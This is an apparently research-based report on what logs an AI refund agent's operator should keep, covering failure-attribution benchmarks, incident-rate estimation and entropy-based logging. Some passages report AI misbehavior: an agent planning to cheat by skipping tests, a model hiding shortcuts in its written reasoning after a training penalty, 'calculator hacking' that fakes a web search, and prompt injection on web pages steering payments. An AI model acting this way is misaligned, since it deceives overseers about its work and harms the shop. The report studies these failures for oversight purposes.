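Zhu and Pu (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They simulated agents that had to update a particular ticket, document or order. To stage a fault, they made one of nine components choose a valid reference to the wrong item. No error appeared then, or some steps later when the software looked up the reference and updated the wrong item. A final check found the mismatch. Five language models then read 216 traces with faults and 96 without, and had to say whether a fault had occurred and which step had introduced it.

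With the full trace, all five models detected nearly every fault, but their accuracy at naming the exact step ranged from 33.8% for Qwen 3.7 Max to 97.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Zhu and Pu also tested a trace reduced to the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general conventions. Detection hardly changed, but accuracy on the exact step fell to 0.5% or less. In 99% of their answers, the models named the erroneous update instead of the earlier choice that had led to it. The reduced trace would be enough to trigger an alarm, but an engineer relying on it to make a repair would look in the wrong place.

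They then removed one kind of record at a time, using 144 of the faulty traces:

| Kind of record removed | Accuracy at naming the exact step, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% to 100% |
| The reference that each component chose | 0% |
| The table linking references to actual items, and source documents | 9.0% to 66.0% |
| Links between steps | 56.2% to 100% |
| Tool inputs and results, and changes of state | 81.2% to 100% |
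| Expected and actual results in the final check | 39.6% to 99.3% |
| Final status and error messages | 41.0% to 100% |

The experiment's design helps explain the 0%. Zhu and Pu staged the faults in pairs that differed only in which component had made the wrong choice. With the chosen references removed, the two traces in a pair were identical, so no reader could have been right more than half the time. The models scored 0% rather than about 50% because 98.1% of their answers named the step where the reference took effect. The experiment confirms that a log needs some record that differs between the causes, but the design determined which record that would be. If injected text misled the refund agent, the decisive record might be the page. The references in this experiment also resemble the order number that the refund agent passes to a tool, and are not written reasoning.

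Four of the five models did at least as well without the tool inputs and results as with them. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about later steps can draw a model's attention away from the origin of the failure. By Good's theorem, free information cannot hurt a reader who uses it correctly, so this is a weakness of these models. The shop still has to work with the readers it has, and a test can show when a signal distracts them.

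In a further test with the identical pairs, Zhu and Pu told the models to decline to name an origin if the evidence did not single one out, then showed them traces that fitted two origins equally well. On the more detailed of these traces, Claude Opus 5 named an origin anyway in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Telling the models to rule out alternatives before answering cut the rates to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9% for the first three and made no difference to the other two. However, it also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more of the cases that the evidence did settle, 34.0% compared with 24.3% before.

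The shop should therefore count "can't tell" separately from a wrong answer when scoring the test. After a "can't tell", an engineer still makes the repair that is best without a record, but a confident wrong answer may lead them to switch to a worse one.

### Tests on real failures

Other studies use failures that nobody planted, so people have to work out the causes afterwards. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Its labels identify the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or just under half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers before they discussed them. The best automated methods named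 the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Another dataset, AgentRx, contains 115 failed runs with hand-written labels, according to Zhu and Pu. It covers structured software workflows, incident management, and tasks with web pages and files.

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents produced but not the inputs they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures with full records from three systems, two for general research tasks and one for programming. They then removed parts of the record and had an investigating agent, which could search through each trace, look for the cause:

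| Records available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task description, agent settings and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

These results are better evidence about which records matter in practice, because nobody designed the failures around a particular record. The inputs to a step include the text of any page the agent had just read, so the 11-point drop in the third row supports keeping copies of retrieved pages. The 7-point drop in the second row supports keeping settings and standing instructions. The "up to 76%" improvement that Chen and colleagues report is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. Even with everything available, the investigating agent missed the exact step 70% of the time.

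For choosing a repair, identifying the right component probably matters more than identifying the right step. If the refund agent went wrong while reading web pages, an engineer who blames the second page instead of the first will still repair the page handling. Some of the apparent errors may also come from the labels. The experts' initial agreement was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The investigating agent also did worse without the right answer to the original task, finding the right component in 59% of cases and the right step in 26%.

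The two datasets also use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose the refund agent misreads a rule and a later check that should have caught the mistake lets the payment through. Zhang and colleagues would blame the misreading, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the check, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. These approaches lead to different repairs, and so to different hit rates for the same record, though neither is wrong. The shop has to choose which one to use before it stages anything.

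Chen and colleagues also let an investigator rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a change would make the run succeed. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and the faulty component from 65.9% to 66.7%. A rerun needs the right software version and settings, so part of the value of recording them is that it makes reruns possible, though that part was small in this test.

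The smallest log would keep only what the agent finally told the customer. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a set of tests in which agents answer questions from stored monitoring data, includes an analysis of 216 failed runs. The final answer contained a visible failure in 43.1% of them, while linked records of the run added information about the failure in 93.5%. These percentages measure what the records contained, not whether a reader could find the cause. They still suggest that a shop keeping only its agent's replies would see no sign of failure in many failed runs.

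### The reader's share of the hit rate

A hit rate depends on both the record and who reads it. In Zhu and Pu's main experiment, one model reached 33.8% accuracy and two others reached 97.2% using the same full traces. The shop should run its tests with the engineers or models that will investigate its real incidents, and expect the rates to change when the investigators do.

Methods for reading traces are improving quickly. *FALAT* (Rafi, 2026) traces how each step depended on earlier ones, then checks whether correcting a suspected step would have been enough to make the run succeed. This improved results on Who&When. *DeFA* (2026) describes a similar method that maps how an error spread through a run. *DeFA* also reports an experiment that removed parts of the method but left the log unchanged, so its results are about how to read a log and not what to put in it.

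It isn't clear how much better models could get at finding the failing step in a trace. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) starts from the poor results of models given only a trace and a question. It examines whether the models lack the ability to find the failing step or encode the information internally but fail to express it. If they do encode it, hit rates could rise without any change to the logs. A low hit rate with current models is therefore a weaker reason to drop a record than a finding that the record looks the same whatever the cause of the failure.

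### Written reasoning

Written reasoning differs from the shop's other signals because it is the model's own account of its work. It can be very informative. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. The natural way to measure the value of written reasoning is to give some investigators only the agent's actions and others the reasoning as well, then compare how often each group finds the cause of a failure.

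An agent's logged reasoning may not be much use without the inputs that prompted it. Chen and colleagues note that the logs in Who&When can include fragments of reasoning, but not the exact instructions and earlier messages the agent saw. An investigator with such a log can't tell whether the agent reasoned badly or was given bad information. If the refund agent wrote "the policy allows refunds after 90 days", the shop would need the policy page to know whether the agent had misread it.

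Training can also make written reasoning less revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research from 2025 in which penalizing models for thinking about cheating could lead them to hide it. Google later measured a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or scoring well without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

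Even for a reader who noticed every mention, the hit rate of the reasoning would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. Anyone counting mentions would also have drawn the wrong conclusion, because language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent while features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, such language stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

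If the hit rate of the shop's 90% record fell similarly, to 64%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%, the record's value would drop from $48,000 to $27,200 per incident. The shop would probably not notice, because the model's provider does the training. It should repeat its staged failures whenever the provider changes the model, and log the model version so that an investigator knows which rates apply to an old trace. Copies of pages and records of payments are less affected, because training can change how an agent responds to a page but not what the page contained.

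### Failures nobody thought to stage

Testers can only stage causes they have thought of. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes made GPT-4o excessively flattering. If so, testers who staged one fault at a time would have missed that cause and could not have measured how well any record revealed it.

Accuracy rates from staged failures are also likely to be too high for real ones. When Zhu and Pu repeated their removal experiment with new faults from the same generator, the results with full traces changed by at most 4.9 percentage points. But on 218 of the real failures that Chen and colleagues collected, the same five models named the right step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, compared with 33.8% to 97.2% for the staged faults. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the tasks were different, experts had to judge the true causes, and Zhu and Pu shortened long inputs. The content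 of the records mattered for real failures too, since hiding it reduced accuracy to zero, compared with nearly zero for the staged faults.

A test can make the rates look especially good by giving the models a list of possible components and steps to choose from, as Zhu and Pu did. A real investigator may not have such a list. The rates can also look better if the faults occur late in a run. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the investigating agent found the right step for 8% of failures that began in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. If the shop's testers planted every fault just before the payment, they would probably overestimate how well the log helps investigators find mistakes in the first lookup.

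The shop can test for some of this by having one person stage the failures and another choose the log. The person choosing sees only some of the failure types, such as injections and misread instructions. The shop then tests the chosen log on the others, such as order lookups that fail because of a request limit. If the log does well on those, it has at least worked for failures it was not chosen to reveal. The test still covers only failures that the person staging them could imagine, so the shop should keep some probability for "other causes" and accept that it can only guess the rates for them.

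A broad record is more likely than a narrow one to reveal those other causes. In a test made up of staged injections, an injection detector's yes-or-no output might be as useful as a full copy of the policy page. But if the failure came from an outdated refund limit on that page, an investigator could find it in the copy and not in the detector's output.

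## Estimating incident rates and losses without incident data

Staged failures can show how useful a record would be after an incident, but not how often incidents will happen. The operator of a new agent has no past incidents to count. The operator can often still decide whether to keep a record by working out how common incidents would have to be to justify its cost, then judging whether the true rate is likely to be higher or lower.

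### The break-even rate

A record's break-even rate is the incident rate at which its expected value equals its cost:

Break-even rate = yearly cost of the record / value of the record per incident

Suppose the refund shop's record, worth $48,000 per incident, consists of copies of retrieved pages that cost $4,000 a year to store (illustrative figures, like all those for the shop). The break-even rate is 4,000/48,000, or one incident in 12 years. On their own, the copies are worth storing if incidents happen more often than that. If the shop already stored other signals that revealed the same causes, the copies would add less value and the break-even rate would be higher.

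Few people could give a credible incident rate for an agent that was deployed last week, but many could say whether they expect incidents more often than once in 12 years. For an agent that reads outside web pages and pays out money, the answer is probably yes, so the shop can decide to store the pages without estimating the exact rate.

The same approach works for losses. With the earlier probabilities, the copies are worth 24% of the cost of a wrong repair, so a shop that is unsure of that cost can see how much it matters:

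| Cost of a wrong repair | Value of the copies per incident | The copies pay if incidents come more often than |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $12,000 | Once in 3 years |
| $200,000 | $48,000 | Once in 12 years |
| $1,000,000 | $240,000 | Once in 60 years |

Whether the copies are worth their cost depends only on the product of two uncertain numbers, the yearly incident rate and the cost of a wrong repair. They are worth it when that product exceeds about $16,700.

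### What clean tests can show

An operator might hope to show by testing that incidents are too rare to justify a record. Suppose the agent completes *n* test tasks without an incident. If the true chance of an incident is *p* per task, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time.

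After 10,000 clean tasks, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At 100,000 requests a year, that still allows 30 incidents a year, which is 360 times the break-even rate of one in 12 years. The break-even rate is equivalent to one incident in 1.2 million requests, so the shop would need about 3.6 million clean tasks, or 36 years of its normal traffic, to show that storing the copies costs more than it saves. Even at one cent each, that many tests would cost $36,000, enough to store the pages for nine years.

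Showing that the copies are worth storing takes far less evidence. If the true incident rate were at or below break-even, the chance of an incident in the first 60,000 requests, or about seven months, would be less than 5%. A single incident in that time would therefore be fairly strong evidence for storing the pages, although the page behind it might be gone by then.

The rule of three assumes that tests resemble real use and that each task is independent. Fraudsters undermine both assumptions, because they choose their requests and can try again after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which an agent attempts a dangerous task with several steps and fails every test. In one example, the task has four steps and the agent fails ten tests of each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these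 results are enough to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they are enough to certify the same limit for only 10 attempts.

The difference comes from how risk grows with repetition. If each of *k* steps has a small chance *p* of success, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *B* × *p*^*k* when failures erase all progress, but (*B* × *p*)^*k* / *k*! when they erase none. A fraudster who can keep building on the same conversation with the refund agent is closer to the second case. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that no step is easier in deployment than it was in the test, which they cannot check from the tests.

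The rule also fails if testers ignore early failures and count only the latest clean run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing, and the bound holds no matter when the tester decides to stop. In a trial on records of real coding sessions, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10%. The shop could use the method to check whether its list of causes has large gaps, but 10% is much too coarse to compare with one in 1.2 million.

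Losses are even harder to bound. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can limit the expected loss from unseen failures if an extremely rare event can do unlimited harm. The shop is better placed than many operators because its refund limit caps the loss from any one payment. A fault that repeats across thousands of payments could still be expensive, so a daily limit on total refunds would make the loss estimate more reliable.

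### Updating a stated prior

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the incident rate, which is more conservative than the shop needs. To decide whether a record is worth keeping, the shop needs the expected rate, which it can estimate by stating a prior and updating it as requests come in.

A convenient way to state a prior for a rate is as imaginary past experience. Suppose the shop's starting estimate is one incident every five years, but it holds this view weakly, as if it had seen half an incident in two and a half years. If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate, and the prior has the standard form for this problem (a gamma distribution), then after *k* incidents in *t* years:

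Expected yearly rate = (0.5 + *k*) / (2.5 + *t*)

The 10,000 clean test tasks amount to a tenth of a year of traffic. They lower the expected rate from 0.2 to 0.5/2.6, or about 0.19 incidents a year, and the copies are still worth about $9,200 a year. The expected rate falls to the break-even rate of one incident in 12 years only after three and a half clean years. This is much shorter than 36 years because the shop no longer requires near-proof that the rate is that low.

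The result depends heavily on how firmly the shop holds its prior. If it had started from two imaginary incidents in ten years, which is the same average, it would need 14 clean years to reach break-even. The calculation requires both a best guess and how much experience that guess is worth, but people often state only the guess.

A standard formula does not avoid the problem, because even one that looks neutral can contain a strong, pessimistic assumption about very rare events. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) smooths its failure counts with (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), where *K* is the number of failures in *N* trials. This is a reasonable way to avoid dividing by zero. But if the shop used the formula as a forecast after 10,000 clean tasks, it would expect five incidents a year, about 26 times the estimate from its own prior.

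### Asking experts and scoring them

A prior can come from people who know the system, but their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Roger Cooke's classical model, described in *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018), tests them first. Each expert answers the questions that matter, along with calibration questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

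A well-calibrated expert who answers ten calibration questions should expect one true value to fall outside their ranges. Three or more would fall outside by chance 7% of the time, four or more 1%, and five or more 0.2%. These probabilities serve as a score for accuracy. The analyst multiplies this accuracy score by a score for how narrow the ranges are, and weights each expert's answers by the product. Accuracy scores vary far more than narrowness scores, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

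Most experts do badly on such tests. Across 33 applications of the method, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports worse results from a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, in which only 4 of 72 experts passed the usual threshold. These experts were new to the method and worked remotely, which may explain part of the gap. Averaging each panel's estimates with equal weights still produced acceptable accuracy, but the ranges were very wide. Weighting the experts by performance made the combined estimates more than twice as informative and only modestly less accurate.

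The shop could write calibration questions about its own operations, such as how many customers disputed a refund decision last month or how often the order lookup failed. It should draw the questions from different periods and systems. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), an expert can get a very low score because of one anomaly that affects several questions. If half the questions concerned a week when the lookup service was down, an engineer who didn't know about the outage could get all of those wrong.

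Expert judgment about AI has further problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and that checking their estimates against real outcomes is an unresolved challenge. Collecting estimates is also slow. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), each of nine security experts had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

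An exercise of that size could easily cost more than the $4,000 a year that the shop is deciding whether to spend. The shop could instead ask three or four engineers for a range and compare each range with once in 12 years. If every range lies on the same side, weighting the engineers would not change the decision.

### Near misses

Near misses are more common than incidents, so an operator can count them sooner. Ezell and colleagues quote the OECD's matching category for AI, hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

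The nuclear industry has the best-known method for quantifying near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program ranks events at power plants by how close they came to a severe accident. For each event that passes an initial screening, analysts calculate the probability that it would have gone on to damage the reactor core, given what had already failed. Hunter (2025) reports in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the screening left 24 for analysis as potential precursors.

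Counting precursors provides much more information than waiting for accidents. An earlier NRC report counted 138 precursors in a decade, but the last one with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage was in 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant.

The refund shop could do something similar. Suppose that four times in a year, text on a web page leads the agent to request a payment it should not make, and a separate check blocks the payment each time. If the shop estimates that the check would miss one such request in 20, the expected rate is 4 × 1/20 = 0.2 incidents a year, or one every five years. The shop can also work backwards from the break-even rate. With four near misses a year, the copies are worth keeping if more than one near miss in 48 would become an incident. The shop can judge this more easily, and can test it by sending bad requests to the check.

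This method has two weaknesses. First, the NRC gets its conditional probabilities from detailed risk models of individual plants, and nobody has anything comparable for a typical AI agent. Second, an attack that gets past both the agent and the check may cause harm without any earlier near misses, so a year without near misses is weak evidence of safety. An organization also has to record blocked requests in order to have near misses to count.

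### Public incident databases

Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents, but a rate taken from those reports would probably miss many small losses. Ezell and colleagues explain that current databases rely on voluntary reports and largely on public information. A chatbot that insults a customer may well make the news, but a shop that loses a few hundred dollars to a manipulated refund agent has little reason to tell anyone.

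A database also counts incidents but not the tasks that agents performed. Suppose a database lists three incidents a year like the shop's, among agents that together handle a billion requests a year. If one incident in 100 becomes public, the true number is 300, and an agent with 100,000 requests a year would average one incident in about 33 years. If only one in 1,000 becomes public, it would average one in about three years. The first rate is well below the break-even rate and the second is well above it. The database doesn't include the share of incidents that become public, so it can't be used to choose between the two estimates.

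Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports could double because agents became less safe, companies used more of them, or journalists became more interested. Databases are more useful for finding causes that the shop had not considered and could now stage. An entry can also show that a kind of incident is possible, which is a good reason not to give it a prior probability of zero.

### Forecasts from test queries

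Researchers have developed ways to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Because a model's output is partly random, an input that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Repeated sampling can show how likely each input is to cause a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to extrapolate from a small test set to a large deployment:

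1. For each test query, they estimate the probability *p* that the model's output shows the unwanted behavior.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as the query becomes riskier.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to find the score that only one query in *n* would exceed, where *n* is the number of queries expected in deployment.

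The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave. For many distributions, the upper tail takes on the same simple shape whatever the rest looks like.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a broader set of tests on the riskiest single query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

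Accuracy within a factor of ten is impressive for events that the test never produced, but it may not be enough to settle the shop's decision. A forecast of one incident every five years would be compatible with anything from two a year to one in 50 years. The shop would also have to extrapolate 1,200-fold, from 1,000 test tasks to one incident in 1.2 million requests, while Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test set. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold if fraudsters adapted to the agent.

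In later work, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a rare harmful output with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating the query would require. They also find that an innocent rewording of a query can change that chance by several orders of magnitude. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead tries to make a model's rare failures easier to forecast by fine-tuning it.

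These methods estimate how often a model misbehaves on a given kind of input, but the shop must also estimate how often it will receive that input. If 50 pages with hidden instructions reach the refund agent each year and it obeys one in 250, the shop should expect one incident every five years. Testing can help estimate how often the agent obeys, but the number of pages depends on how many people try to cheat the shop.

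Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, use past conversations with real users to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, have the new model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves. For types of misbehavior whose frequency later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts.

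Predicting the actual rates was harder. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of their largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real software, and engineers can reduce those differences. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the previous model's rate would continue.

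Replaying old requests with a simulated payment tool would be a sensible check before switching the refund agent to a new model, but it wouldn't reveal the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The shop has only 100,000 requests a year to replay, so even a failure that occurs at 12 times the break-even rate could easily not appear in the replay.

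### When no probability is credible

Sometimes all these sources together leave a range so wide that picking one number from it would be arbitrary. The shop can then use minimax regret, a rule that doesn't require a single estimate. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice the shop could have made had it known the incident rate. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

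| Choice | Regret if there are no incidents | Regret at one incident in five years | Regret at 30 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the pages | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Do not store them | $0 | $5,600 | $1,436,000 |

Storing the pages causes at most $4,000 of regret a year. Leaving them out causes more than that if incidents happen more than once every six years, which is twice the break-even rate. The shop should therefore store the pages unless it can rule out a rate that high, and 10,000 clean tests are far from enough to do that.

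This rule is weak because the most extreme case determines the answer, however unlikely it is. If the shop considered 30 incidents a year for every possible signal, it would store almost everything. The $1,436,000 is also exaggerated, because an operator that noticed an incident would presumably start storing pages soon afterwards and would lack them for only the first incident or two rather than all 30. The worst case is more realistic for fraud that stays hidden for months.

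That delay is one reason to keep information that nobody can recreate. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area whose future value is uncertain. Preserving the area keeps both options open, because development cannot be undone. If better information will arrive in time to affect the decision, preservation has an extra benefit, now known as option value, that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

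Deleting a page copy is irreversible in the same way. Suppose the shop has a batch of copies and expects a fraud review next month. Keeping the batch until then costs $500, and keeping it for the rest of the year costs another $2,500. There is a 3% chance that the review will find an incident, in which case the copies are worth $48,000. If the shop had to decide now whether to keep the batch all year, it would delete it, because keeping it would cost $3,000 and the expected value is only $1,440. But it can wait for the review and pay the extra $2,500 only if the review finds an incident. The expected cost is then $575, so keeping the batch for now is worth $865.

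Option value is a reason to keep records only if the shop will learn something useful and is prepared to delete the records afterwards. It is much smaller for information that is also available elsewhere. Storage also carries irreversible risks, because deleting a log does not undo an earlier theft of customer data from it.

### Made-up numbers and sensitivity analysis

One objection is that the inputs are partly made up. When the shop multiplies a guessed incident rate by a guessed loss, the result, such as $9,600 a year, looks like a measurement. A manager may trust it more than the guesses behind it, and someone who wants a particular answer can adjust the prior to get it.

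Sensitivity analysis is the usual reply. The analyst varies each uncertain input over a plausible range and checks whether the decision changes. For the page copies, starting from one incident every five years and a cost of $4,000, the results are:

| Input | Range | Value of the copies per year | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that injection is the cause | 0.3 to 0.5 | $5,200 to $14,000 | No |
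| Error in the staged-failure tests | $33,000 to $63,000 per incident | $6,600 to $12,600 | No |
| Incident rate | Once in 20 years to once in 2 years | $2,400 to $24,000 | Yes |
| Available repairs | Both at once for an extra $30,000, or only one | $1,520 to $9,600 | Yes |

The shop can stop arguing about the chance of injection, because any value in the range leads to the same choice. For consulting experts, Colson and Cooke similarly recommend identifying the key uncertainties first, because quantifying one may not be worthwhile if it hardly affects the decision. The easiest next step is probably to ask the engineers whether they could make both repairs at once. That takes one conversation, and the answer could affect the choice more than years of clean tests would.

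Varying one input at a time can miss combinations. A 0.3 chance of injection leaves the decision unchanged, and so does a rate of one incident in eight years, but together they reduce the value of the copies to $3,250 a year. Sensitivity analysis still relies on judgment to set the ranges, but it makes the guesses visible, so a colleague who thinks once in 20 years is too pessimistic or too optimistic can see whether the disagreement affects what the shop should store.

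## Measuring how far a log narrows down what happened

Every estimate of a record's dollar value depends on guesses about incident rates and losses. Research on conventional software offers a measure that avoids these guesses by counting how many ordinary runs of a program would produce the same log. If ten different runs would all produce the same log, an investigator can't tell from it which one took place.

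### Entropy and remaining entropy

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and each bit removed halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Eight equally likely runs have an entropy of 3 bits, because three halvings leave one. Some runs are usually more common than others, so the general formula uses their probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p(x)* × log₂ *p(x)*

Here *x* is a path, the sequence of steps a run takes, and *p(x)* is the share of runs that follow it. *The Game of Twenty Questions* (Zhao, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2017) applies the formula to a function with four paths in HDFS, a system that stores large files across many machines. If the paths were equally common, the entropy would be 2 bits. If one path accounts for 90% of runs and the others for 5%, 4% and 1%, the entropy is only about 0.6 bits, since anyone who guesses the common path will usually be right.

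A log reduces this uncertainty by sorting the paths into groups, where all the paths in a group produce the same log. The remaining entropy is the average uncertainty within the groups:

Remaining entropy = Σ over *l* of *P(l)* × *H*(paths that produce log *l*)

In the HDFS function, logging one rare path and a step that three of the four paths share leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty. Logging the three rare paths and nothing on the common one leaves none and slows the function by only 0.02%. HDFS's developers had already chosen the same places by hand.

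The paper's title refers to a guessing game in which a good yes-or-no question rules out half of the possibilities. A logging statement also gives a yes-or-no answer about whether the run reached that point in the code, but its overhead depends on how often it prints an entry. A statement that half of all runs reach may be very informative, but a few statements on rare paths can together reveal as much with less overhead.

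### Nine paths through a small function

Later the same year, *Log20* (Zhao, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2017) described a tool that chooses where to put logging statements, given a limit on how much they may slow the program. Its worked example is a function that finds the largest of three numbers. Rejecting a list of the wrong length is one path. Otherwise, the function compares each of the three numbers with the largest so far, and each comparison may or may not produce a new maximum, which gives eight more paths. If all nine are equally likely, the entropy of the path taken is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

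| What the function logs | Average entries per run | Remaining entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3.17 |
| Rejected lists | 0.11 | 2.67 |
| Each new maximum | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| Rejected lists and each new maximum | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| Each comparison and each new maximum | 4.00 | 0 |

The 1.28 bits come from counting the paths that produce each number of "new maximum" entries. One path produces three entries, three paths produce two, three produce one, and two produce none. The remaining entropy is therefore 2 × (3/9 × log₂ 3) + 2/9 × 1.

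The last row reaches zero only because the order of the entries shows which comparison produced each new maximum. Log20 ignores order, partly to save computing time and partly because order is unreliable in software that does many things at once. Without the order, using only the number of entries, the last row would leave 1.06 bits, the same as the row above it, with almost three times the overhead.

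Some logs rank above others whatever the probabilities of the paths. If every group of paths that one log leaves indistinguishable fits inside a group that another log leaves, the first log never has more remaining entropy. This is a simple case of Blackwell's ranking, because the first log contains all the information in the second. Logging only rejected lists and logging only new maximums produce groups that don't nest this way, so neither ranks above the other. Entropy still gives each a score, but the scores depend on how common each path is.

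### Searching for a good set of places

A program with *n* places to log has 2^*n* possible logs. A single HDFS write request passes through 1,402 places on average, far too many to try every combination. Log20 uses dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers:

1. It samples real runs to find how common each path is and how many entries each place would add to an average run.
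2. It sorts the places from the fewest entries to the most.
3. It considers the places one at a time. For every budget up to the limit, it compares the best set found so far with a set that includes the new place. To build the second set, it subtracts the cost of the new place from the budget and adds the place to the best earlier set that fits what is left.
4. It keeps whichever set has less remaining entropy.

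This does not always find the best set, because the number of bits a place removes depends on what else the program logs. Zhao and colleagues give an example with six equally likely paths and a limit of 3.67 log entries per run. The program can log at three places, A, B and C, which add 1.33, 1.67 and 2.00 entries per run respectively. Logging B and C together would leave no uncertainty about which path the program took.

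When the method reaches C, it has 1.67 entries left for other places. It has already kept A as the best set for that budget, because A alone leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty and B alone leaves 1.00. It therefore tries A with C but never B with C, and it settles on A and B, which together leave 0.33 bits.

The flaw made little difference in the one test against an exhaustive search. Zhao and colleagues used ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, and limited the search to 25 places so it could finish. Log20 found the best set for 9 of 13 budgets and came within 0.0001 bits of the best result for the other four.

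### Bits removed and failures explained

On HDFS, Log20 reduced the entropy of 2,350 sampled requests from 6.41 to 0.91 bits with fewer than two log entries per request, which is like narrowing about 85 equally likely paths to about two. Further entries removed less and less entropy. Log20 needed 0.22 entries per request to match the remaining entropy of the developers' default logs, which used 3.87 entries per request.

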